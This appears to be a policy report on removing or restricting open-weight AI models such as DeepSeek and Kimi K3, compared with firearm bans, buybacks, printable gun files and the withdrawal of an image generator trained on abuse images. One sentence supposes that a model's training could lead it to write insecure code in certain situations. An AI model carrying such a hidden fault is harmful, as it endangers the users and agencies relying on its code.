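Most of the risks listed in the order concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have extensive legal power to access private companies' infrastructure. People who open a DeepSeek account give the company personal information, and it may also track their devices. DHS worries that prompts from government staff or suppliers could reveal something useful about Americans or government programs. It also cites security research that found serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

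Only the warning about the models clearly applies to weights on a machine with no connection to DeepSeek. DHS offers much less support for it than for the other warnings. The sources DHS cites include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and the study of the app. A model could still be dangerous without sending data to China, for instance if its training led it to write insecure code in certain situations.

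Very little public evidence of compliance exists. Press reports on the order do not give the number of agencies that found DeepSeek on their systems, removed it or obtained an exception. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. An agency that reports no DeepSeek products may have none, or may not know what its suppliers use.

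### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers

DHS did not define the phrase that determines how much an agency has to look for. Four products show how broadly it might apply.

The DeepSeek app is easy to restrict because it is DeepSeek's own product, it sends prompts to China, and an agency can uninstall it and block its connections.

An agency might instead have downloaded DeepSeek's weights and run them on a server without internet access. The order probably still applies, because the weights are also DeepSeek's product, although most of the order's reasons do not apply to this use. The agency may have paid nothing for the weights, but the duty to remove products isn't limited to purchases. By third-party products, DHS probably meant things like an American company's search tool that runs the same weights.

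The third product is a model that an American university trained on answers generated by DeepSeek. It contains none of DeepSeek's weights and sends nothing to China. But the university ran DeepSeek to produce the training data, so in a literal sense it developed its model "using" a DeepSeek implementation. DeepSeek has used the same method to make small models, training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model. Those are clearly DeepSeek products because DeepSeek published them. If the university trained Llama on the same outputs, the status of its model would depend on whether the phrase covers training on another model's outputs.

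The last product is a payroll program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. It fits the everyday meaning of "developed using" better than any of the others. Yet the program contains no AI model, and an agency could check its code for faults like any other code. A literal reading would be impossible to enforce, since a supplier often cannot tell which of its programmers used which assistant, let alone who wrote the free software libraries it relies on. When the Pentagon removed Claude, government lawyers let contractors use it to write software under a general licence. DHS could settle the question for DeepSeek with a similar statement.

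The word "implementations" supports a narrower reading, in which a product counts only if it contains a working copy of a DeepSeek model or connects to one. This reading would cover the search tool but not the payroll program, and probably not the university's model. A cautious supplier may not want to rely on it, because the supplier could lose a federal contract if CISA disagreed.

A Senate bill on the same subject is worded much more narrowly. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. A provision on intelligence agencies listed in ETO AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and proposals, also refers to the application and its successors. Agencies could enforce such wording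 fairly easily, but it might not cover DeepSeek's model weights on an offline server, and it is even less likely to cover an American company's tool that runs them.

DHS had a good reason to write something broader, because a supplier could otherwise sell the agency a slightly altered and renamed DeepSeek model. CISA can also grant exceptions for harmless products. But an agency can request an exception only for a product it knows about, and 60 days is a short time to question every software supplier.

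A workable definition has to start from the risk. To stop prompts from reaching China, DHS could ban services that send data to DeepSeek's servers, without restricting offline copies. To protect agencies from hidden faults in the weights, it could ban products that run DeepSeek's weights or any weights made from them by further training, merging or compression. Neither ban would cover the university's model, which leaves a gap if training on outputs can pass on a fault, but suppliers would know what to declare. Agencies have to rely on such declarations because they have no dependable way to trace a model's origins.

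Even a definition based on weights gets complicated after a few generations of models. Southeast Asia's main regional models have drawn on both American and Chinese ones, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). An agency that bought a translation tool from the region would need to know which model version it used, and might need to check again after each update.

### Kimi K3 and the proposals for wider limits

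By independent measures, Kimi K3 was within one generation of the best American models, so private companies had a serious reason to use it. According to Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, the Trump administration was reportedly considering two responses: putting Moonshot, the model's developer, on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, or making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". The government could also extend the limits on its own purchases.

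These measures would have quite different effects on existing and future copies:

| Measure | New downloads | Commercial hosting in the US | Copies already on private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Little direct effect | Mostly lawful, but riskier for firms that work with Moonshot | None |
| Sanctions | Legally uncertain | Large hosts could not make the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires | Almost none |
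| Liability for hosts | Harder if the rule covers download sites | Most would probably stop | None, and more people might make their own copies |
| Procurement limits | None for the public | Ends for government work | Removal only from agencies and some contractors' work |

The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, so it is a poor tool for controlling what the company gives away. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and technology, and might delay its next model, but existing copies of Kimi K3 would remain in place. Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but that the government had held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* summarises the story.

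Sanctions go further because they can forbid Americans to do business with a company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, it would lose its American customers, including those who pay to use Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers. Sanctions could also make it illegal for large hosts to sign the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires, so they would have to drop the model or run it without permission. Smaller hosts do not need the agreement, but many would probably drop the model anyway to avoid legal risk.

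The government probably could not legally forbid the download itself. Sharma thinks that a true download ban "may not even be lawful". The First Amendment protects the right to receive information, and the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A court might decide that a file of weights is more like a machine than a book, but the government could not count on that ruling.

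Liability for hosts would have the greatest effect on commercial use, though much would depend on what "hosting" means. It could mean running Kimi K3 for customers, as a cloud company does, or storing the model's weights for others to download. If the rule covered only companies that run the model for customers, those who lost their service could still download the weights and run them on rented machines. If it also covered the companies renting out the machines, they would need to know what their customers run. An executive order could not create this liability on its own, so the president would have to find an existing law that supported it.

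Procurement limits are the most legally secure restrictions, because the government is deciding what it will use itself. They can also have considerable indirect effects, since a supplier with both public and private customers may decide it is simpler to keep Chinese models out of all its products than to maintain two versions.

### The arguments over restricting Chinese models

The administration objects partly to how Chinese companies trained their models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models since late 2024 and training their own models on them. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the White House's technology adviser has called this practice, known as distillation, "malicious exploitation" of American technology.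 The DHS order does not cite the September accusation. Removing DeepSeek from an agency would not reverse the distillation, although a trade blacklist could punish the companies involved.

Other officials and legislators are worried about dependence on China. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, and pointed to the program to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from American telephone networks. That program shows that late removal can be expensive. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. According to Sharma, the work is still unfinished after six years.

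The comparison with Huawei supports early action, though not necessarily a ban. An organisation can replace a model much more easily than a network of radio masts, at least until it has adapted models from one family, built software around them and trained staff to use them. Sharma argues that dependence on Chinese models is still shallow for this reason. The Huawei program also paid network operators to replace their equipment, whereas an agency that removes DeepSeek has to pay for a substitute from its own budget, even though DeepSeek may have cost it nothing.

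Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Several signatories have a direct interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips that open models run on, and Meta has published many such models. Their position is still reasonable, because a restriction based on openness would also affect American models and the companies that build on them.

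Some critics with no commercial stake agree with part of the letter. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that the industry campaign went too far. Open models, like closed ones, carry foreseeable risks in ordinary use, so their developers should also have to reduce those risks. Such a duty comes too late for Kimi K3, but it could improve the next release if the US government could enforce it against a company in Beijing.

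*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, opposes export controls more firmly. It argues that they fail to achieve their aims and do serious harm, and that defenders against cyberattacks benefit when capable models spread widely. It also rejects the claim that open models discourage investment in better ones. But it accepts that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act, which is close to the case for regulating hosts.

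Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, objected to the DeepSeek order, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promising to protect Chinese companies' rights. Yet Beijing has reportedly considered its own export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. Such controls would stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its next model, which no American measure can do.

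### What the government had adopted by December 2026

All US restrictions on Chinese models known to be in force by December 2026 apply to public bodies' own systems and purchases. The annual defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. A law passed that month also restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, and the DHS order then covered civilian agencies. Some states have kept Chinese models off government devices. Sharma noted in September that every restriction Congress had enacted worked through government purchasing. By mid-October there was still no blanket ban.

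In early October, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued an AI policy that officials could use immediately in new contracts, before formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Such a rule is easier to introduce than a removal order because suppliers can read it before they bid, but it doesn't affect products bought under earlier contracts until those contracts end or are amended.

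US agencies had to remove DeepSeek at once or ask for an exception, while private companies did not have to do anything. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives public authorities until 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance.

### Whether chokepoints are enough

To reduce private use as well, the government has to find someone it can regulate. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For Kimi K3, the possible chokepoints between Moonshot and the user are the download site, the cloud host and the chip supplier.

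Export law has usually placed few limits on published model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that in January 2025 the Biden administration brought some closed models' weights under export controls but excluded published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Kimi K3 is also being imported into the United States, not exported from it. The Commerce Department could try to treat an American host's foreign customers as recipients of an export, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but the same legal objections would apply.

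Chips are a more natural target for export controls, because a model as large as Kimi K3 needs many data-centre chips and a government can restrict their sale far more easily than the copying of a file. Such controls work best against foreign hosts that have not yet bought their hardware. They do not affect chips already in use, and they become less effective as China produces more chips. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026.

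Offline use is the clearest limit on the argument. A bank with enough chips can run Kimi K3 in its own data centre without buying access. Regulators could still identify the bank and order it to stop, but they would have to deal with users one at a time instead of acting at a chokepoint.

Foreign hosts are a different problem, because an American customer can reach a server abroad almost as easily as one at home. In a hypothetical example, American hosts handle 700 of every 1,000 requests to a model, foreign hosts handle 200, and users run 100 on their own machines. The United States then forbids American hosting, and every American host complies. Of the 700 requests they handled, 280 move to foreign hosts, 70 move to users' own machines, and 350 go to other models. Requests to the restricted model fall from 1,000 to 650.

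More generally, if h is the share of use that passes through the regulated hosts and m is the share of that use which moves elsewhere without changing models, use falls by

h(1 − m)

or 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% in this example. Complete obedience by the hosts therefore says little about the total effect. The fall is larger if users have a good alternative model, because fewer of them will go to the trouble of finding another host.

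In the same example, requests to foreign hosts rise from 200 to 480. If some of those hosts are in China, the rule worsens the main danger DHS cited, because prompts that used to stay on American servers now go abroad. American hosts can also screen requests for misuse and respond to court orders, which foreign hosts may not do. A government mainly worried about data might do better to allow Chinese models on approved American servers and restrict only the services that send prompts to China.

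The US government has some influence over hosts abroad. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. But that was one highly visible government project. A small company that rents out a few servers attracts much less attention, and a customer who loses one such host can look for another.

The chokepoint argument is therefore strongest for large models that most people use through a few companies, and only while those users have few alternatives. It also depends on future releases. Sharma argues that countries which adopt Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. As with old power plants, restricting later Chinese models could keep Kimi K3 in use for longer, unless its users had another open model worth switching to. Sharma complains that American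 laboratories treat open models as a side project.

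## Firearms owned before a ban: exemptions and buybacks

Firearms, like downloaded AI models, are spread among private owners whom a government may be unable to identify. When the United States banned certain semi-automatic guns in 1994, it let people keep the ones they already had. Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 instead banned people from keeping newly prohibited guns and paid owners to hand them in.

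### The American exemption of 1994

A semi-automatic gun fires once for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. The US law, which ran for ten years from 13 September 1994, banned some of these guns as "assault weapons". It named 18 models and also covered guns with at least two military-style features, such as a folding stock. It also banned most magazines (the containers that feed ammunition into a gun) that held more than ten rounds.

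Both bans exempted anything made before the law took effect, and owners could keep or sell the exempt items. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) estimated that about 1.5 million assault weapons and at least 25 million large magazines were exempt. Legislators dropped a requirement to register later sales of the exempt guns from the draft law, so officials had no record of who bought them.

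The stock of exempt magazines grew after the ban because importers could bring in foreign magazines if they certified a manufacture date before the cutoff, which American officials could hardly check. Nearly 4.8 million arrived between 1994 and 2000, equal to 19% of the estimated stock when the ban began, and importers had permission to bring in 47.2 million. An exemption based on age needs reliable proof of age, which could also be hard to get for an AI model, since anyone can change the date on a file. A public record of the model's original release would help.

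Manufacturers also made more guns while Congress was debating the ban. Between 1990–91 and 1993–94, production of assault pistols rose by 69% and production of AR-15-type rifles by 81%, compared with 47% for all handguns and 22% for all rifles. Speculators expected the guns to gain value once nobody could make new ones. Koper and colleagues warned that a debate about widening the ban would probably have the same effect.

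Some manufacturers then sold slightly altered versions of the banned guns. Intratec removed two military-style features from its TEC-9 pistol, the assault weapon that criminals used most often, and sold the result as the AB-10, short for "after ban". The AB-10 could still use the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines, which were exempt from the ban, so buyers could still legally get much of what Congress had tried to prohibit.

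### Prices and crime after the ban

An exemption can still reduce crime if it makes the existing guns scarce and expensive. Koper and colleagues therefore followed prices, adjusted for inflation:

| Exempt product | Around the time of the ban | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols | Little change in yearly averages | Little change, while cheap handguns lost value |
| Assault rifles | Up by nearly a third from 1993 to 1995 | Back at the earlier level from 1996 |
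| Large handgun magazines | More than doubled from 1993 to 1995 | Still nearly 80% above the 1993 price in 1998 |
| Large rifle magazines | Up by over 40% from 1993 to 1994 | Close to the earlier level by 1998 |

The extra guns made before the cutoff apparently satisfied collectors and speculators within a year or two. Handgun magazines stayed expensive for longer. But a TEC-9 cost about $260 before the ban and a magazine for it about $16.50, so someone who could afford the pistol could probably afford a magazine at twice the old price.

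The crime data fit these prices fairly well. In six cities, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But the use of other guns with large magazines stayed steady or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four places with data. These magazines mattered more because, before the ban, guns fitted with them made up 14% to 26% of guns used in crime, compared with about 2% for assault weapons.

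Any effect on deaths was bound to be hard to detect. If a ban halves the use of guns that account for 2% of gun crimes, it affects 1% of gun crimes, and many of the people who would have committed those crimes will use another gun. Gun violence was also falling across the country for other reasons. Police seldom recorded what magazine a gun had, and they could not always tell an exempt gun from a later, legal version with the same name.

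Koper and colleagues thought renewing the ban might eventually cut the number of gunshot victims by at most 5%, and probably by less. They based this limit on a study of one city, where attacks with more than ten shots produced nearly 5% of gunshot victims. Even a 1% reduction would have spared about 590 people in 2000. They thought it was too early to judge the ban because so many exempt magazines were still in use.

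Congress let the ban expire on 13 September 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* records opponents' arguments that the ban's definition relied on largely cosmetic features and that criminals rarely used the banned guns. Koper's evidence supports both points, but neither applies well to large magazines. Ten years was too short to test a limit on magazines while tens of millions of old ones were still legal to buy.

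### How Australia and New Zealand paid for surrender

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, as well as self-loading and pump-action shotguns. Owners in most states had a year from 1 October to surrender them for payment. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within four weeks. Owners could surrender them for payment between 20 June and 20 December.

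The Australian National Audit Office examined Australia's buyback in *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), and New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General examined New Zealand's in *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). Leigh and Neill calculate in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010) that Australia's buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns. The estimate of Australia's total gun stock below is based on that figure.

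| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns collected | About 640,000 | 61,332 by February 2020, including some that gunsmiths had altered to make them legal |
| Estimated total | Roughly 3.2 million guns of all kinds; number of banned guns uncertain | 55,000 to 240,000 banned guns |
| Payments to owners | A$304 million | NZ$102 million by December 2019, with about NZ$120 million expected |
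| Running costs | A$57 million to states and territories, and about A$4 million for publicity | Up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the first estimate |
| Price rule | National schedule of values, based on market prices | 95%, 70% or 25% of a base price, depending on condition |

Australia paid about A$475 a gun on average. It raised the money through a one-year increase in the levy that helps pay for public health care. In New Zealand the expected total comes to nearly NZ$2,000 a gun, though this includes payments for magazines and parts.

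The accounting firm KPMG set New Zealand's base price for each make and model from market prices just before the attack. For a gun with a base price of 2,000, the owner received 1,900 if it was nearly new, 1,400 if it was used but worked well, and 500 if it was in poor condition. KPMG also had to consider that some guns might be worth more in parts than whole, which would have rewarded owners for dismantling them. Of the people surveyed at collection events, 78% thought their payment was fair, but the survey did not include owners who stayed away.

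A buyback can also bring in weapons that the government did not plan to buy. Australians began handing in weapons that had already been illegal before 1996, and a federal office told the states that it would reimburse payments for these too, although the law did not allow it. The states spent at least A$7.5 million on such weapons, including A$460,000 that the Northern Territory paid for 22 aircraft cannon, and Parliament had to change the law afterwards. The Australian National Audit Office suggested that the government could have offered these owners an amnesty without payment, as New Zealand did for people without a gun licence.

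### What officials could not count

New Zealand's police did not know what share of the banned guns they had collected, because they had licensed owners without recording most of the guns. One estimate put the number of banned guns at 240,000, which would mean the police had collected or altered only about 26% of them. Another estimate, 55,000, was too low, because the police had collected or altered more guns than that. A research institute that reviewed the estimates for the police had little confidence in any of them, partly because owners could turn some legal guns into banned ones by adding a part.

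The police did, however, have records for one group of guns, the military-style semi-automatics, which people could own only with a special endorsement on their licence. By February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 of the 15,037 guns on record, and another 4,211 were going through the process. That left 817, or about 5%, for officers to follow up. Owners with an endorsement may have been more careful to obey the law anyway, but the police also knew who they were and called them.

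The Office of the Auditor-General found that police had run the scheme well but could not determine whether it had delivered value for money. Soon after the attack, the New Zealand government also proposed a register of all firearms. A register helps only if somebody keeps it up to date, and the country had abandoned an earlier paper register for most guns in 1983 after finding errors in 66% of the entries.

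Australia had no national register either. Governments promised one after Port Arthur, but the program to build it began only on 1 July 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Progressing delivery of the National Firearms Register Program*. In South Australia, owners surrendered 52,365 guns. Police spent two years looking for the guns that owners had kept, but gave up with hundreds still in circulation, according to The Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999).

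### Whether fewer Australians died

In Australia, firearm suicides fell from 2.2 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 0.8 in 2006, and firearm homicides fell from 0.37 to 0.15. Both rates were already falling before the ban, and researchers disagree about how much the buyback added to the decline.

Chapman and colleagues (2006) compared national trends before and after the reforms. According to Leigh and Neill, Chapman's team found evidence of a decline in firearm suicides, and perhaps in homicides. Chapman's team also counted 13 mass shootings between 1979 and 1996 and none in the following ten years. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven. If mass shootings were independent random events, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand, but they may not be independent, since one attack can inspire another. Australia tightened its other gun laws at the same time,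 so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the buyback.

Baker and McPhedran (2007) used a similar method and got similar results, but interpreted them very differently. Lee and Suardi (2010) tested for a sudden change in the trends in 1997 and found none. They concluded that the reforms "did not have any large effects on reducing firearm homicide or suicide rates". An Australian shooters' association cited those words for InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017). Because owners surrendered their guns over a whole year, any effect may have been gradual, and a test for a sudden change could miss it.

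All these studies use national data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the buyback from anything else that changed around 1997. Leigh and Neill instead compared states and territories. If removing guns saves lives, deaths should fall most where people surrendered the most guns per head. They estimated that withdrawing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, roughly the national figure, cut firearm suicides by almost 80%. Their estimate for firearm homicides was about as large but much less precise. They found no significant change in deaths by other methods, which suggests that people did not simply switch to those.

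An 80% fall is surprisingly large for a scheme that removed a fifth of the guns, and only six states and two territories can be compared. Leigh and Neill point to surveys in which the share of households with a gun fell from 15% in 1992 to 8% in 2000. If many households gave up their only gun, the effect could be larger than expected from the number of guns removed. But the surveys were eight years apart, so some of that fall may have come before the buyback.

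The evidence that the buyback reduced deaths is stronger for suicide than for homicide. Between 1995 and 2006, firearm suicides fell by 65% and other suicides by 27%. Firearm homicides and other homicides both fell by 59%, so the national figures alone give little reason to credit the buyback for that decline. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in a more recent review that the strongest studies are consistent with fewer firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but cautioned that other changes in those years may explain part of the decline.

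Earlier studies of buybacks in American cities found little or no effect. According to Leigh and Neill, the economist Steven Levitt gave three likely reasons: people hand in the guns least likely to be used in a crime, they can easily buy replacements, and the schemes are small. Australia's scheme was large, and keeping a banned gun or buying another was illegal. The country also had no land borders and no factories making guns for retail sale. Paying owners probably worked there largely because possession was banned and supply was restricted.

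### Canada and Australia in 2026

Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearms since May 2020 (Bronskill, 2026, *CP NewsAlert*), but its compensation programme has been much less successful than Australia's. *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), an appeal by a gun owners' lobby group that opposes the programme, reports that the government had received 51,000 declarations from owners by late March 2026, against a target that had moved between 136,000 and 155,000. If each declaration covers one gun, owners had declared between 33% and 38% of the target. *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026) put the share surrendered at 41% in October.

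Owners also had a legal reason to wait. In March the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and the government then extended its amnesty from 30 October to 90 days after the ruling. Owners can keep their guns until then without prosecution. But *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026) reports that on 27 October the public safety minister confirmed the buyback was nearing its end. The lobby group's president accused the government of abandoning its promises of compensation.

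Suppose an owner values a gun at 2,000 and the government offers 1,500. If the offer stays open after the court rules on the ban, the owner loses nothing by waiting, because they keep the gun if the court overturns the ban and collect 1,500 if it does not. If the offer closes before the ruling, an owner who waits and loses gets nothing, so waiting makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 75%. An early payment deadline therefore encourages owners to surrender their guns, but it also penalises them for waiting to learn whether the ban is lawful.

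Australia began a second buyback after gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. The federal government passed the necessary laws in January (The Jakarta Post, *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*, 2026). In New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, the buyback opened on 2 November 2026 (The Point, *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback*). No other state had signed up by late October, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026), which put the expected number of guns in the hundreds of thousands. The Australian Capital Territory had said in August that it would join. It has 23,000 guns and more than 7,000 licence holders (CNA, *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*, 2026).

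The New South Wales scheme pays up to A$1,000 for guns above a new limit of four per owner, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). In 1996 the law determined which guns people had to give up, but under the new limit an owner with seven guns can choose which three to surrender, and will probably keep the four most useful. The scheme may therefore reduce the number of guns by much more than it reduces the danger from them.

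### Printable gun files

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for making a mostly plastic pistol with a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department ordered it to take them down while officials decided whether publication broke the rules on exporting military technology. The group complied, but Forbes reported that people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites outside the group's control.

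In 2013, the State Department argued that making something available online to foreigners amounts to exporting it, much as the Commerce Department later argued against Anthropic. The State Department had a stronger case, because people who downloaded the files received the technology itself. But the files were also information that Americans wanted to share with one another, which raised a free-speech objection.

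Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A federal judge refused to let it republish the files while the case continued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the group published and later lost, the files would stay online, but if it waited and won, it could publish then. The dissenting judge objected that the government was suppressing lawful speech in the meantime. The majority's argument is strongest for files that nobody has released and much weaker for those that people had already copied in 2013.

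In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the group publish the files. Several states sued to stop this, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the permission, a few days after the files had gone back online. The group argued that the files were already available elsewhere. Lasnik answered that posting them on a well-known site was not harmless just because a determined person could find them in some remote part of the internet. The same reasoning supports delisting AI models from popular download sites. The group's founder, Cody Wilson, then began selling the files to American customers by post, because the order concerned online publication.

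The administration moved most of these export controls to the Commerce Department in 2020 but still required a licence to post ready-to-use gun files on the open internet. A federal judge blocked the transfer for the files, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Eight years after the first takedown, the government still restricted publication, and copies from 2013 still circulated. No government tried to buy the files back, since a seller could keep a copy, as a seller of model weights could.

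Legislators have since paid more attention to what people do with the files. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to distribute the files to unlicensed people in the state. A 2022 federal rule required serial numbers on many kits for home-made guns, and required licensed dealers to mark any unnumbered gun they took into stock, including printed ones. The Supreme Court upheld the part about kits in 2025.

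Some governments have restricted possession of digital blueprints for printable guns. Since 2015, people in New South Wales have faced up to 14 years in prison for possessing one without authorisation. Canada's law of December 2023 is narrower because prosecutors must prove that a person possessed or shared the files in order to make or traffic guns. This protects a researcher or a curious downloader but makes convictions harder. Under either law, police are most likely to find the files when they already have a reason to search somebody's computer.

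## Image generators withdrawn after release and bans on possessing them

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the training data behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator, included images of child sexual abuse. People had been downloading the model for more than a year. Its developer later withdrew it, and download sites removed thousands of other image models. The UK passed a law against possessing models adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, but the law had not taken effect by late August 2026.

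### The Stanford report and the cleaned dataset

The data came from LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion captioned links to web images, which the nonprofit LAION had published for research. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. The researchers found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, fewer than one in five million of the links in the index.

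PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes the report's recommendation that generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most prominent of these generators.

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 of these links, many of which were probably dead already. LAION (2024) also explained how holders could clean old copies by comparing them with the new release and deleting any links missing from it, though LAION could not make anyone do this. The deleted links include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison does not reveal which led to abuse images.

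Thiel told Fortune (2023) that a dataset scraped from the whole internet should have been confined to research, if it was built at all. LAION answered that publishing a dataset lets outsiders inspect it, as Thiel had done, whereas many companies keep their training data secret. Publishing the dataset did make the fault easier to find, but it also made it harder to correct, because no central authority controls the copies. LAION complained that it had learned of the report from journalists only a day before publication, which left it little time to act.

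### Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning the dataset did not change any model already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford report, until Runway, which created it, removed it on 29 August 2024.

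Runway called the model's withdrawal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public, so outside pressure probably contributed.

Several companies could have acted sooner, but each had a reason to leave the decision to another. Stability AI had paid for the computing power to train the model, but said it had neither released nor maintained this version. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself. Civitai, a site where people share image models, continued to offer it and hundreds of derivatives. It said it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. These replies appear in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024),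 an article by AI safety specialists who had campaigned for the removal.

They also reported that people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before it disappeared. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million downloads a month from the site by early 2025, so somebody had evidently put a copy back. The lower figure does not show that use had halved, because one person or program can download a model many times, and anyone who already had the file did not need to download it again.

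### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues mainly studied derivatives that imitate identifiable people. Using Civitai's programming interface, they collected data on all 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Most were small add-on files that alter a general image generator the user already has. Removing an add-on from a website therefore leaves the underlying generator in place, and add-ons still work for people who kept a generator after it was withdrawn.

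The researchers then sampled 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They read each model's name and description to decide whether it was meant to depict a real person. Just over 2,000 models were, and 96% of those depicted women. Fewer than 200 of the 2,000 were on Hugging Face.

A few people had made most of the "Celebrity" models. Of 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had shared just one each, so the other half had shared about 96% of the models. One user had shared 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific uploaders. Given these figures, a ban would probably slow the supply of new models, but people had already downloaded the average model about 430 times.

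The study cannot show how many people used the models or what they made with them. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and download counts do not give the number of users. Some creators may have misused or omitted the "Celebrity" tag, and the study did not cover models that people kept private. It also did not measure models for producing child abuse images, which offenders usually share in more restricted places. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) offers some support for the total, because it found 33,804 models of real people among 221,304 files on Civitai.

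### Civitai's removals in 2025

At the time of the count, Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive images of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. In May 2025 the company lost its card-payment processor (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). It then banned all models designed to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted these models and pornographic models in general (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

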